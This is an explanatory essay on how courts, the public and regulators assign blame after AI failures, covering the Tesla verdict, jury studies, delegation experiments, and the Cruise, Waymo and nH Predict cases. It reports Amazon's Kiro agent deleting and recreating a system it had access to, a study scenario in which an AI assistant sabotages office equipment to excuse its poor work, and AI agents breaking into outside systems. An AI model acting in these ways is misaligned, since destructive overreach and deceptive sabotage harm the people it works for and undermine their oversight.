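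Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of those three states have asked the court to reverse the verdict or order a new trial, or at least cut punitive damages to three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending in *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

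In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), a lawyer for the Washington Legal Foundation argues that there is no basis for punishing Tesla because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But shares of fault have to add up to 100%, so Tesla's share partly reflects how careless the driver, McGee, was. If he had been watching the road and made a small mistake, the jury might have given Tesla 70% for the same conduct. A share of 33% therefore can't show that a company behaved well enough to escape punishment. The foundation's other argument, that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, would support its conclusion if true.

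The verdict loosely fits the finding that people blame the driver more than the machine when both fail. Awad's participants mostly rated the car on its own scale, while the Miami jury divided a fixed total between the driver and the company. The jury had also sat through a trial about one specific driver who wasn't looking at the road. The case ended differently from the Uber crash in Tempe, where prosecutors charged only the safety driver. A civil jury can find a driver mostly at fault and still make the company pay, whereas prosecutors decide separately whether to charge each party.

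### Colorado's rule for developers and deployers

In Nguyen's cases, the same company develops and deploys GenAIZ, but many companies use AI that someone else built. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which replaces the state's earlier AI Act, covers automated systems that influence important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and insurance. If someone sues over such a decision under the state's anti-discrimination laws, the court must divide fault between developers and deployers according to their "relative fault".

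Suppose a lender rejects an applicant based on a score from another company's software, and a court finds that the decision was discriminatory. The court might assign 60% of the fault to the lender for ignoring warnings about the software and 40% to the developer for its poor design. The developer is liable only if the lender used the software in a way that the developer had intended, advertised or agreed to. The law also cancels any contract term that would make one company cover the other's liability for discrimination. Otherwise, a powerful developer could make its customers accept all the liability in advance.

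The law gives courts no new grounds for shifting liability to the applicant. But it also creates no new joint and several liability, so if the developer went bankrupt, the applicant might lose 40% of the compensation unless another law allowed her to collect it from the lender. The lender can't defend itself by pointing out that an automated system was involved.

The rule is also narrow. It would not help the family of a patient who died because Astra misjudged his chest pain, unless the misjudgment was unlawful discrimination. It covers decisions made from 1 January 2027, so no court has applied it yet. The state's attorney general opened draft rules for the law to public comment in August 2026, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026).

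### Whether mock jurors can stand in for a court

Mock jurors are given settled facts. In a real trial over a missed brain bleed, the jury would look at the scan and hear experts for each side disagree about whether a competent radiologist would have seen it. The hospital's lawyer might present the AI's error rate, and the patient's lawyer would then call a witness to dispute it, so disclosing error rates could have a much smaller effect in court. Participants in the radiology study also decided only whether the doctor had met a duty of care. A real jury that finds the doctor did not must still decide whether the mistake caused the injury and how much the injury is worth.

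The participants differ from real jurors too. Nguyen and colleagues recruited only people with at least a bachelor's degree, made them pass a test of arithmetic and reading, and encouraged anyone who struggled with it to withdraw. Of the 312 people who opened the survey, 94 gave up. This screening was sensible for an experiment about complicated rules, but real juries include people who would have failed the test, and those people might be more confused by the rules or pay less attention to them.

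Participants in these experiments judged the case alone, but jurors decide together, and a jury's verdict is not an average of its members' opinions. If juries of 12 were drawn at random from the two groups in the 2026 radiology experiment, about 94% would start with a majority for the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, and about 47% when the radiologist had read it twice. That is a gap of 47 percentage points between juries before discussion, compared with 22 between individuals. If the initial majority usually won, the experiments would understate how much the second reading helps the radiologist. But discussion might also persuade jurors that the second reading made no difference to the patient, in which case the experiments would overstate its effect.

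Deliberation could affect blame leakage in a similar way. Only about a third of Nguyen's participants blamed the AI at all, so jurors who did would be a minority on many juries. They would have to explain to the others why the victim or the user should take on the AI's share of the blame, and a reason that satisfies one person filling in a form might not persuade the other jurors.

Real verdicts come from actual juries, but very few of them involve AI, and the cases that reach trial are not typical. Penn State notes that most malpractice cases settle out of court and out of the public record. In those cases, what lawyers expect jurors to think still affects the payment. Mock jurors may be a reasonable guide to what real jurors would think, as long as lawyers rely on the comparisons, such as one reading against two, and don't treat 75% as the patient's chance of winning.

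## Whether officials and managers escape blame by using an AI

The hospital board, rather than the nurse, chose to use Astra in the triage case. Officials and managers often decide whether to hand a task to an AI, ask it for advice or do without it, and they may wonder how that choice will affect the blame they receive if something goes wrong.

One prediction is that officials and managers will be blamed less if they follow an AI's recommendation and more if they overrule it. The legal scholar Harry Surden imagines a judge who releases a defendant despite a high risk score from an algorithm. The defendant then commits another crime, and the judge looks reckless because the score is on the record. If she had followed the algorithm's recommendation, she could have pointed to it in her defence. The rival prediction is that the public will hold the judge fully responsible because deciding was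 her job, and may think worse of her for leaving the decision to a machine.

### Paying less for a machine's failure

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested the first prediction with real money. In 2019, each of 149 people at a German university solved ten visual puzzles. They then chose whether another participant's bonus would depend on their own answers or an agent's. For about half, the agent was a fellow participant, and for the rest it was an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The computer picked one of the ten answers at random, and the other participant got the bonus only if it was correct.

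That participant could then raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 units, worth €4. Participants had to name an amount for each possible case before they knew which one had occurred. The table shows the average adjustment in units:

| Whose answer counted | It was right | It was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer (human agent available) | +20.3 | +7.3 |
| Human agent's answer | +20.9 | +8.3 |
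| Own answer (machine available) | +23.8 | +8.5 |
| Machine's answer | +27.0 | +13.0 |

On average, participants paid a reward even after a failure, so "punishment" here mostly means a smaller reward. Delegating to a human did not reliably protect people from punishment. People who delegated to a machine that failed received about 4.4 units (44 cents) more than people in the same group who failed by themselves (*p* = 0.041). Feier and colleagues conclude that machines can help people avoid punishment.

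The evidence that a machine protects people better than a human agent does is weaker than it looks. When the outcome was a failure, delegating was worth 4.4 units in one group and 1.0 in the other, but a rough calculation from the published averages and *p*-values suggests that a gap this large could easily be due to chance (*p* of about 0.2). Delegating to the machine also earned about 3 extra units when it succeeded, though that difference wasn't reliable either. Participants may simply have approved of using the algorithm, whatever the result.

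The decision-makers didn't seem to expect any protection. In the machine group, 56% delegated, compared with 46% in the human group, but the difference could be due to chance. People were more likely to delegate if they thought they had made many mistakes in the puzzles. Feier and colleagues find it reassuring that nobody seemed to exploit the machine, but warn that people might once the effect becomes widely known. With only 44 cents at stake, participants had little reason to plan ahead.

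People may also use an AI to feel less responsible themselves. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman gave participants $10 to divide with someone else. About 35% chose to involve ChatGPT in the transfer, although this made the experiment much longer, and they gave away significantly less than the others. Participants with a more generous disposition used ChatGPT more, which fits Tontrup and Sprigman's view that using it eased their consciences. It also makes it less likely that the difference arose because people who already planned to be selfish chose the AI more often. The public may still blame an official who uses an AI and feels less responsible as a result.

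### Discrimination by a public body

Dutch citizens don't seem to excuse a public body for discrimination just because an algorithm did it. In *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered survey experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands. Participants held public organisations no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by a human. The sample was large enough that the experiment would probably have detected even a modest reduction.

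This seems to conflict with research by Bigman and colleagues, which Feier and colleagues cite, showing that people feel less outrage when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. Both findings could be true, because outrage may depend on imagining a prejudiced official, while people can hold an agency responsible for a discriminatory system without thinking anyone there was prejudiced.

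Alon-Barkat and colleagues did find that participants held an agency less responsible when an outside supplier had developed the algorithm than when the agency had developed it in-house. This makes some sense, because an agency that wrote the software should be better able to find its flaws. But an agency that buys software still chooses it and can test it before using it on citizens. Alon-Barkat and colleagues warn that outsourcing could leave gaps in accountability, and private companies develop most of the algorithms that governments use.

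### Judges who follow or overrule an algorithm

Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested both parts of the shield prediction in a case much like Surden's. In their story, a judge grants probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian while driving drunk again. Some participants read that the judge decided alone. Others read that an algorithm, an experienced probation officer or both had advised her, and that she either followed a recommendation of probation or overruled one of prison.

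Before analysing the results, the researchers registered three predictions. They expected the judge to be blamed less if she followed the algorithm and more if she overruled it. They also expected a probation officer's advice to protect her from blame about as well as the algorithm's, and advice from both to protect her most.

The first experiment used two samples representative of the US population, with 2,765 people in total. Participants blamed the judge about 9 points more on a 100-point scale when she followed the algorithm than when she decided alone. As predicted, they also blamed her more when she overruled it, by about 6 points, but no more than when she followed it or overruled the probation officer. Participants did blame the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they didn't blame the judge any less. Getting advice from both the algorithm and the probation officer didn't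 reduce her blame either.

These effects were small (*d* between 0.16 and 0.28) and did not affect whether participants would vote for the judge. In a second experiment, with a third representative sample of 1,423 people, the differences were in the same direction but not statistically significant. The algorithm probably made little difference to blame, and there is no sign that it shielded the judge.

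In the second experiment, participants with the most trust in experts blamed the judge about 33% more for overruling the algorithm than those with the least. This may explain why overruling it added so little blame on average, since most participants didn't trust experts enough to blame her for it. Some participants thought that a judge who followed the algorithm had abdicated her responsibility. As one put it, judges should use their own judgment because "they hold the office". Ozer and colleagues estimate that this attitude accounts for about two-thirds of the extra blame for following the algorithm, though that extra blame was only about 2.6 points out of 100 in this experiment.

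Mock jurors were much less forgiving of radiologists who missed a bleed that an AI had found, perhaps because a judge can reasonably reject a forecast that a defendant will reoffend. The judge in the story also made only one kind of error. If she had instead followed advice to imprison someone who would never have driven drunk again, nobody could have known it was a mistake.

### What judges do in practice

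Real judges seem to act as if following a recommendation gives them some protection. Kentucky scores defendants for the risk they pose before trial. According to the Minneapolis Fed, scores in the version used from March 2011 ran from 0 to 24, and scores of 14 or more counted as high risk. Judges at first saw only the score. From June 2011, they also received a recommendation, but only in cases below a cutoff, according to a summary in *Algorithmic Help* (Plausibly Exogenous, 2023).

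In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used this change to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient bail decisions 30–40% more common. For example, if judges would otherwise have been lenient in 50 of 100 such cases, they would be lenient in 65 to 70 with the recommendation. Albright's 2024 version of the paper estimated a 50% increase.

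Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces judges' liability for mistakes, an effect the 2024 version calls "reputational cover". This is plausible because judges already had the score, so the recommendation gave them no new information about the defendant. But it did tell them what the state considered appropriate, and a busy judge may have welcomed a default. Bail records don't show whether fear of blame influenced judges' decisions.

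Despite the effect on marginal cases, reforms in Kentucky and Virginia changed incarceration rates little or not at all, according to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018). The brief also reported that judges varied hugely in how closely they followed the tools.

Elections provide more direct evidence that judges worry about blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges facing competitive partisan elections were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct before trial changed little. Detention is the safer choice for a judge who wants to keep her job, because voters may hear about a released defendant who hurts someone but probably not about one she detained needlessly. However, judges who wanted to look tough might have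 detained the same people without the algorithm.

Ozer's results suggest that judges who expect an algorithm to shield them from public blame are mistaken. But those judges may be thinking of voters who hear an election opponent say that the judge ignored a warning, whereas Ozer's participants read a short, neutral story.

### Managers looking for someone to blame

Managers have to think about what their bosses will accept. Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch, in *Managerial advice-taking*, asked 143 managers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland to forecast sales of walking aids. Each received a recommended forecast from either a marketing expert or an AI. The researchers deliberately made the recommendation poor and paid managers slightly more if they corrected it well.

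Anyone whose forecast was off by more than 10% had to write a justification to the company's board. Some managers could avoid this by leaving the recommendation unchanged, in which case the adviser would take the blame. The table shows how much managers changed the recommendation on average:

| Adviser | No way to avoid justifying a bad forecast | No justification if they changed nothing |
|---|---|---|
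| Marketing expert | 5.1% | 2.8% |
| AI | 5.2% | 6.0% |

When managers could blame the marketing expert, they made smaller changes to a forecast that needed correcting. They didn't do the same with the AI, although they rated it just as competent. Aschauer and colleagues suggest that managers expect their superiors to accept a human scapegoat more readily than a machine. That is a reasonable guess about real offices, but it doesn't quite fit the experiment, whose rules excused managers from writing a justification whichever adviser they had. The evidence is also thin, because only 23 managers had a human adviser they could blame and the difference between the advisers fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.059).

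Managers who felt more at ease interacting with an AI made smaller changes to its forecast when they could blame it (4.5% against 6.9%). This pattern is just as uncertain (*p* = 0.071), but if it is real, an AI that people feel at ease with could make a more attractive scapegoat, even if its forecasts are no better.

Maasland and Weißmüller (2022), in *Blame the Machine?*, asked 288 young professionals and graduate students in Germany whether they would let an algorithm decide whom to promote or whom to dismiss. Participants were somewhat more inclined to delegate dismissals than promotions, which is consistent with wanting to avoid blame. But this depended heavily on whether they had tested the algorithm first and how much they trusted its forecasts. Overall, their reluctance to use an algorithm outweighed their wish to avoid the decision.

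### Employees who used AI

An employee who blames ChatGPT for bad work will probably get little sympathy from colleagues. In *The Bot Made Me Do It* (Magni and Tang, 2026), 341 business students in Singapore imagined preparing a presentation with figures from a spreadsheet by a colleague called Alex. The spreadsheet was either sound or full of obvious mistakes, such as misspelled months and impossible values. Alex had got help with the formulas from either ChatGPT or a friend.

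Participants held Alex somewhat more responsible for the presentation when the help came from ChatGPT rather than a friend (an average rating of 5.20 against 4.87, *d* of about 0.3). The more responsible they thought Alex was, the more a bad spreadsheet lowered their evaluation. Magni and Tang infer from these two results that using AI increases the penalty for mistakes, but Alex's average evaluation was almost the same with ChatGPT as with a friend. The finding about responsibility is firmer, and it agrees with the bank experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues, in which participants assigned more responsibility to an employee who worked beside an AI.

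Magni and Tang suggest that people expect anyone who uses AI to check its output. An American survey points to what can happen when the company is supposed to arrange the checking. Tilo (2026), in *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?*, reports that TRADESAFE, which sells workplace safety equipment, questioned 514 workers in industries such as manufacturing and construction. They read about a mistake in a safety procedure and said who was to blame if it led to a serious injury:

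| Who wrote the procedure | Blamed company leaders or the safety department |
|---|---|
| A person | 49% |
| An AI, with no review | 56% |
| An AI, with a review | 39% |

Only 9% blamed the employee who handled the unreviewed AI draft, so workers don't automatically blame the nearest employee when a company has plainly failed to organise a check. But leaders and safety staff were blamed least when someone had reviewed the AI's draft, even though the review missed the mistake. A manager could conclude from these figures that a reviewer is worth having whether or not the reviewer catches anything. The survey comes from a company with a commercial interest in safety, which is a reason for some caution about the exact percentages.

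### Amazon and its coding agent

In all these experiments, the researcher decides what went wrong. After a real failure, the organisation involved usually gives its own account first, and it may have a stake in which cause people remember.

In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's AI coding tools had caused at least two outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud-computing business. According to GeekWire's summary, four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let an AI agent called Kiro change an AWS system in December. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour interruption. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

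Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. It said the interruption affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one region, and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It also denied that a second event had affected AWS.

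The two accounts of the December outage are largely compatible. Somebody gave Kiro more access than it should have had, and Kiro, if the newspaper's sources are right, used that access to delete the system. The outage probably would not have happened without both. Amazon is right that access controls should stop a destructive change whoever makes it. But comparing Kiro to an ordinary tool leaves out what was unusual about this case, because an ordinary tool doesn't select deletion as the best solution on its own.

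"User error" also covers mistakes by different people. One engineer may have set the permissions wrongly, and another may have let Kiro run unsupervised. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the company didn't require a second person to review such changes until after the incidents. Management was responsible for that last failure, although "user" suggests the person running the tool. An AWS spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* likewise said that Kiro "puts developers in control" and asks for authorisation by default.

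An AI is a less convenient scapegoat for the company that makes it. A hospital that buys an AI can tell the public that the product failed, but Amazon sells agentic tools like Kiro to its customers, so blaming Kiro would have meant criticising its own product.

Amazon described another incident in similar terms the following month. Fortune (2026) reported that, after several outages on Amazon's shopping site, an executive planned to make senior engineers approve AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* says internal documents mentioned a "trend of incidents" linked to such changes. Amazon said only one of the incidents involved AI. By its account, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and the company's systems had let the engineer's error spread further than it should have. Amazon denied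 introducing new approval rules.

Amazon classed the mistake as the user's even where the AI had given bad advice. It didn't name or publicly criticise any individual, and it accepted some fault in its own systems, so this isn't a clear case of a moral crumple zone. Nobody has measured whether the public believed either explanation.

### Why the experiments disagree

Of these studies, only Feier's suggests that other people will go easier on someone for using a machine, and the difference between its machine and human groups may be due to chance, so the studies may not conflict much. But if the effect is real, the study's design suggests some reasons why it didn't appear in the others.

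One possible explanation is that Feier's participants moved real money, while participants in most of the other studies only gave opinions. Saying on a survey that an agency is fully responsible costs nothing. But this can't be the whole explanation, because participants in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) could also use real money to punish people who had acted selfishly after receiving advice, and they punished them equally whether the advice came from an AI or a human. They did judge people's responsibility differently depending on which had advised them, which suggests that we can't safely predict punishment from responsibility ratings, or the other way round.

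The people in that experiment, like Ozer's judge, took advice and then made their own decisions. Feier's delegators handed the task over completely and couldn't correct the result. Observers may be more willing to excuse someone for a failure she could no longer prevent, as long as handing over the task was reasonable.

Whether it was reasonable to delegate to an AI depends on the person's role. People don't expect a student to solve a puzzle for a stranger, especially when an algorithm is just as good at it. But a judge's office requires her to decide, and a public body owes citizens fair treatment however it organises the work. A hospital board that lets Astra sort patients has handed over the task, like Feier's delegators, but it also has a duty to the patients, like the Dutch public bodies. The Dutch participants didn't lower their standard when an algorithm made the decisions, so using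 Astra probably won't protect the board much from blame.

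## How blame shapes regulation after an incident

If people blame the hospital board for the death of Astra's patient, that hospital may change how it uses AI. Other hospitals can carry on as before unless someone responds to the anger by making a rule. Researchers disagree about how well public blame would guide such rules. Some expect people to blame machines too little, and others expect them to demand too much. Killoran and Park are more interested in what people are complaining about.

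### Too little blame or too much

The worry about too little blame comes from Awad's experiments, in which people blamed a machine less when it shared control of a car with a human who also failed. If jurors react the same way, manufacturers will sometimes win cases they should lose, and will have less reason to fix their cars. Awad and colleagues warn that shared-control cars could be badly regulated if juries set the standards, so federal laws may be needed. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, calls the problem a public "under-reaction".

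Federal rules could correct for the public's tendency to blame machines too little, but politicians and agencies also answer to the public. If people overlook a machine's fault because the driver was looking at her phone, few will ask Congress to do anything about the machine. Federal rules would then depend on officials who act without much public pressure, perhaps because they have studied crash data. It is also uncertain how much the public under-blames machines. Awad's nationally representative sample blamed the human and the machine almost equally, and the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* put most of the fault on the driver but still made the company pay.

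In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) found that people want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers before they will accept them. They attribute this partly to algorithm aversion and partly to most people's belief that they drive better than average. Suppose the average driver has four crashes per million miles and a self-driving car has three. A driver who believes she has only two will see the car as 50% more dangerous than she is, although it is 25% safer than the average driver. They worry that if regulators adopted her standard, they would keep the car off the road while people with worse records carried on driving.

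All three of these researchers also worked on Awad's paper. The two arguments are compatible because Awad's participants judged crashes in which a human and a machine shared control, whereas Shariff's were deciding whether to accept cars that drive themselves. The public could easily demand near-perfection from a robotaxi and still be lenient toward a driver-assistance system whose owner wasn't paying attention. Rules that followed public opinion would then be strictest for cars with no driver and most lenient for cars that need a person to supervise them, which people do badly.

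Wanting a wide safety margin may be reasonable, though. A software flaw can affect every car in a fleet at once, and much of the evidence that the cars are safe comes from the companies that run them. Someone who asks for a car five times safer than a human driver may be allowing for the chance that the company's figures are wrong. People can also refuse to ride in a car without wanting the law to ban it, so what they say they would accept for themselves is an imperfect guide to the rules they would support.

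### Blame as a sign of what went wrong

Killoran and Park object to the common view that blaming a computer is just scapegoating. They agree that an AI can't be morally responsible, and that blaming it can help the people behind it escape scrutiny. But they think institutions should treat the complaints as data about what failed. They distinguish three kinds:

| Kind of blame | A typical complaint | What it suggests went wrong | Suggested response |
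|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | "I don't know how it works" | People can't see how the system reaches its decisions | Make the system more transparent and easier to explain |
| Diminished control | "I couldn't change what it decided" | The system has taken over authority that people should have | Restore meaningful human oversight |
| Condemnation | "The system put lives at risk" | The system has crossed an ethical or safety boundary | Change the norms that govern its use, as well as the software |

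The triage death could produce all three. The patient's family might complain that nobody could explain the score. The nurse might complain that she had no way to move him up the queue, and a newspaper might argue that no hospital should let a computer decide who waits. Each complaint calls for a different fix. A leaflet about the algorithm, for example, would not address the nurse's complaint.

Killoran and Park connect these complaints to existing law. Designers already face product liability, and institutions that deploy a system can be negligent. Killoran and Park see complaints about diminished control as a sign that an institution relies too heavily on automation, while condemnation may involve several kinds of liability at once.

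Their article is an opinion piece that draws on earlier research, including Killoran's doctoral dissertation, and it doesn't test whether complaints identify the right fault. Some of the experiments described earlier suggest that they often won't. Arnestad's participants blamed a car's owner more, and its manufacturer less, because the car had a manual mode, even though the owner had no time to use it. A regulator who relied on that reaction would investigate the wrong party. Similarly, a patient may be right that she doesn't understand an algorithm but not know whether its obscurity contributed to the harm. Public blame is therefore more useful for deciding whether to investigate than for deciding who was at fault.

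An agency that waited for complaints would also miss failures that people don't notice. A patient whose insurer stops paying for a nursing home may never learn that an algorithm was involved, so she can't complain about it. The agency would hear mostly about dramatic failures such as crashes.

### From one AI to all of them

An incident can also turn people against systems that had nothing to do with it. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) tested how far a bad impression of one AI spreads to others. In the first of two preregistered experiments, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a person. In one version, the assistant deliberately installs malicious software on company equipment as an excuse for falling behind, and colleagues get into trouble for poor work as a result. In the other, the assistant installs ordinary software and nothing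 goes wrong. Participants then rated how likely this assistant, and assistants of the same kind in general, were to do various immoral things.

The second experiment, with 684 people, gave the assistant a name, Ezal, and asked about all AIs and all humans instead of just assistants. The table shows the average ratings, from 1 to 7, of how likely each group was to behave immorally:

| Group | After Ezal or the unnamed assistant did nothing wrong | After the sabotage | Increase |
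|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (first experiment) | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| Human personal assistants (first experiment) | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| AIs in general (second experiment) | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| Humans in general (second experiment) | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

In the first experiment, one chatbot's sabotage clearly damaged the reputation of chatbots, but one bad human personal assistant also harmed the reputation of other assistants, and the difference between the chatbots and the humans could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). Only the second experiment found the double standard in the paper's title. One AI's sabotage damaged the reputation of AIs, but participants didn't think any worse of humanity after reading about one dishonest human.

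Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as much alike and humans as varied. But participants already had a fairly low opinion of humans from a lifetime of experience, so one more bad example changed it little, while their better opinion of AI was easier to shake. Even after the sabotage, they rated AIs in general as less likely than humans in general to behave immorally.

The first experiment is probably the better guide for regulation. An official deciding whether hospitals may use Astra will compare it with nurses, not with all of humanity, and a scandal about one nurse could also damage the reputation of nurses in general.

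In both experiments, participants rated the AI that committed the sabotage as less likely to behave immorally than the human who did the same (4.53 against 5.30, and 5.17 against 5.58). In the first experiment, the published averages show the human's rating rising more than the AI's, although the paper describes the reverse. So an AI's wrongdoing may harm the reputation of other AIs more than a human's harms the reputation of other humans, even if people think less badly of the AI itself.

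Longoni and colleagues found stronger evidence of a difference in 13 experiments with over 3,000 people on AI in government. As Manoli and colleagues summarise them, participants read about wrong decisions in areas such as welfare programmes. An AI's failure lowered their opinion of other AIs with similar responsibilities more than a human's failure lowered their opinion of other humans. Longoni and colleagues call this "algorithmic transference". The failures in their experiments were mistakes rather than sabotage, which makes them more like the usual failures of a public service.

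How reasonable this is depends on what the systems share. If one Astra ignores chest pain, every hospital running the same version should worry, because the copies will make the same mistake. A nurse's lapse gives much less reason to doubt a nurse across town. But a different company's triage system may have none of Astra's flaws. The experiments measured opinions of the other systems, not support for any rule, so they don't show that people would blame that system or want to ban it.

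### Four cases

Real incidents provide some evidence of what officials do. The table compares four cases:

| Case | What failed | Who got the blame | What changed | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, October 2023 | A robotaxi dragged a pedestrian after another car had knocked her into its path | Cruise, and the other driver, who fled | California suspended Cruise's driverless permits | Cruise |
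| Waymo, 2025 and 2026 | Robotaxis drove past stopped school buses, and one hit a child near a school | Waymo | A software recall and federal investigations | Waymo |
| nH Predict, lawsuit filed in November 2023 | An algorithm allegedly led an insurer to deny care that physicians had approved | UnitedHealth | Several states limited the use of AI in denying claims | Insurers under state regulation |
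| AI agents, 2026 | Agents broke into outside organisations' systems | OpenAI and Anthropic, and in headlines the agents themselves | Companies signed a White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily |

An official response followed the incident in every case, but that alone doesn't show that public blame, or even the incident itself, caused the response.

### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. It stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver.

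The department said the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by first showing officials a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this. A law firm it hired found that employees had tried to play the full video but had trouble with their internet connection, and that they hadn't told the officials about the dragging.

This is good evidence that the incident and the way Cruise reported it led to the suspension, but not that public blame did. Most people first heard about the dragging when the department announced the suspension, so anger about it can hardly have been the cause. If anything, the announcement added to public blame, because people learned from it that the company had withheld information.

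Federal penalties also focused on reporting. Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million in September 2024 over incomplete crash reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and $500,000 that November to resolve a criminal charge over a false report. A more candid company might have faced only a recall. But even before the crash, in August 2023, the state had asked Cruise to halve its fleet after other collisions, so officials may have had less patience with it than with a company with a clean record.

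California treated the failure as one company's and didn't extend the suspension to Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, which continued to carry passengers in the same city. The experiments on generalisation might have led officials to expect pressure to take every robotaxi off the road. Arizona had similarly suspended only Uber after the crash in Tempe.

In September 2024, California passed a broader law that lets police send the manufacturer a notice if a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. It took effect in July 2026 and covers all driverless car companies. The law followed the Cruise crash, but the legislature might well have passed it anyway, because police had no driver to ticket when these cars broke traffic rules.

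### Waymo's school buses

In autumn 2025, a video showed a Waymo car in Atlanta driving around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. NHTSA opened an investigation. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported about 20 similar violations since the start of the school year. In December, Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars to fix the problem. The National Transportation Safety Board, which had investigated the Uber crash, began its own inquiry in January 2026.

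The recall was clearly linked to the violations, since it was meant to correct them. But officials didn't need public outrage to identify the problem. Every state already requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children off, so the cars had broken a familiar norm, and the school district had recordings of them doing it. The case roughly fits the view that blame follows the broken norm, since a human driver who had passed 20 stopped buses would also have been in trouble.

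A crash in Santa Monica, California, that January is a better test of whether regulators hold machines to a higher standard. A Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road from behind a parked vehicle near an elementary school, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation, although Waymo said that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph and that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

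NHTSA's decision to investigate doesn't mean it held the car to an unreasonable standard, even though Waymo estimated that the car did better than a human driver would have. That estimate came from the company under investigation, and it concerns only what happened after the child appeared. A careful driver might have been going more slowly outside a school at drop-off time, and an investigation can look into that.

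In October 2025, a Waymo car killed KitKat, a shop cat well known in San Francisco's Mission District. A member of the city's governing board then proposed asking the state to let voters in each county decide whether to allow driverless cars. This was the clearest attempt to turn anger at one car into a rule for all of them. Neighbours' grief plainly gave the proposal some publicity, but the idea of local control was older. A state bill to give cities more power over driverless cars had failed in 2024, and the Teamsters, a union that represents many drivers, supported tighter restrictions. The cat's death may have given campaigners a chance to promote restrictions they already wanted.

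At the federal level, by contrast, the Department of Transportation relaxed some of its requirements for reporting automated-vehicle crashes in 2025, before the school-bus investigation. Anyone who counted only new restrictions would miss changes like this and overestimate how much incidents tighten the rules.

### nH Predict and insurance denials

According to Killoran and Park, the families suing UnitedHealth allege that the company knew nH Predict had a 90% error rate and kept using it because fewer than 1% of patients would appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing.

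The alleged error rate covers only denials that patients appealed, so it doesn't measure how often denials were wrong overall. If 1,000 patients lose coverage, ten appeal and nine win, the "error rate" is 90%, but nobody has checked the other 990 decisions. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the overall rate lower. But if even a small share of the remaining denials were wrong, many patients went without care and the company never recorded those mistakes.

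In September 2024, California passed a law requiring that a physician or another qualified clinician, not an AI, make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed their own limits in 2025. These laws fit Killoran and Park's scheme. The families' complaint that an algorithm had overruled their doctors was blame for diminished control, and the states responded by putting a clinician back in charge.

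However, the lawsuit may have had little to do with the legislation. California legislators introduced their bill about three months after the families sued, but doctors had objected to insurers' approval procedures for years, and the California Medical Association sponsored the bill. ProPublica had also reported in March 2023 that doctors at another insurer, Cigna, were using a computer system to reject claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account of its system. By the time the later state laws passed, many people were also angry at health insurers for reasons that went well beyond AI.

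Federal rules make the sequence look even less like cause and effect. In April 2023, the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, issued a rule that requires private Medicare plans to follow its coverage criteria and consider each patient's circumstances. The families sued seven months later. In February 2024, the agency explained how the rule applied to algorithms, saying that plans could use an algorithm to help make a decision but couldn't deny care based on its prediction alone. The lawsuit can't have caused the rule, though it may have influenced the explanation.

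The state laws also mostly don't protect patients like those in the lawsuit, who had private Medicare plans, because federal law overrides most state regulation of such plans. So even if public anger about nH Predict did help pass the laws, the rules ended up binding other insurers.

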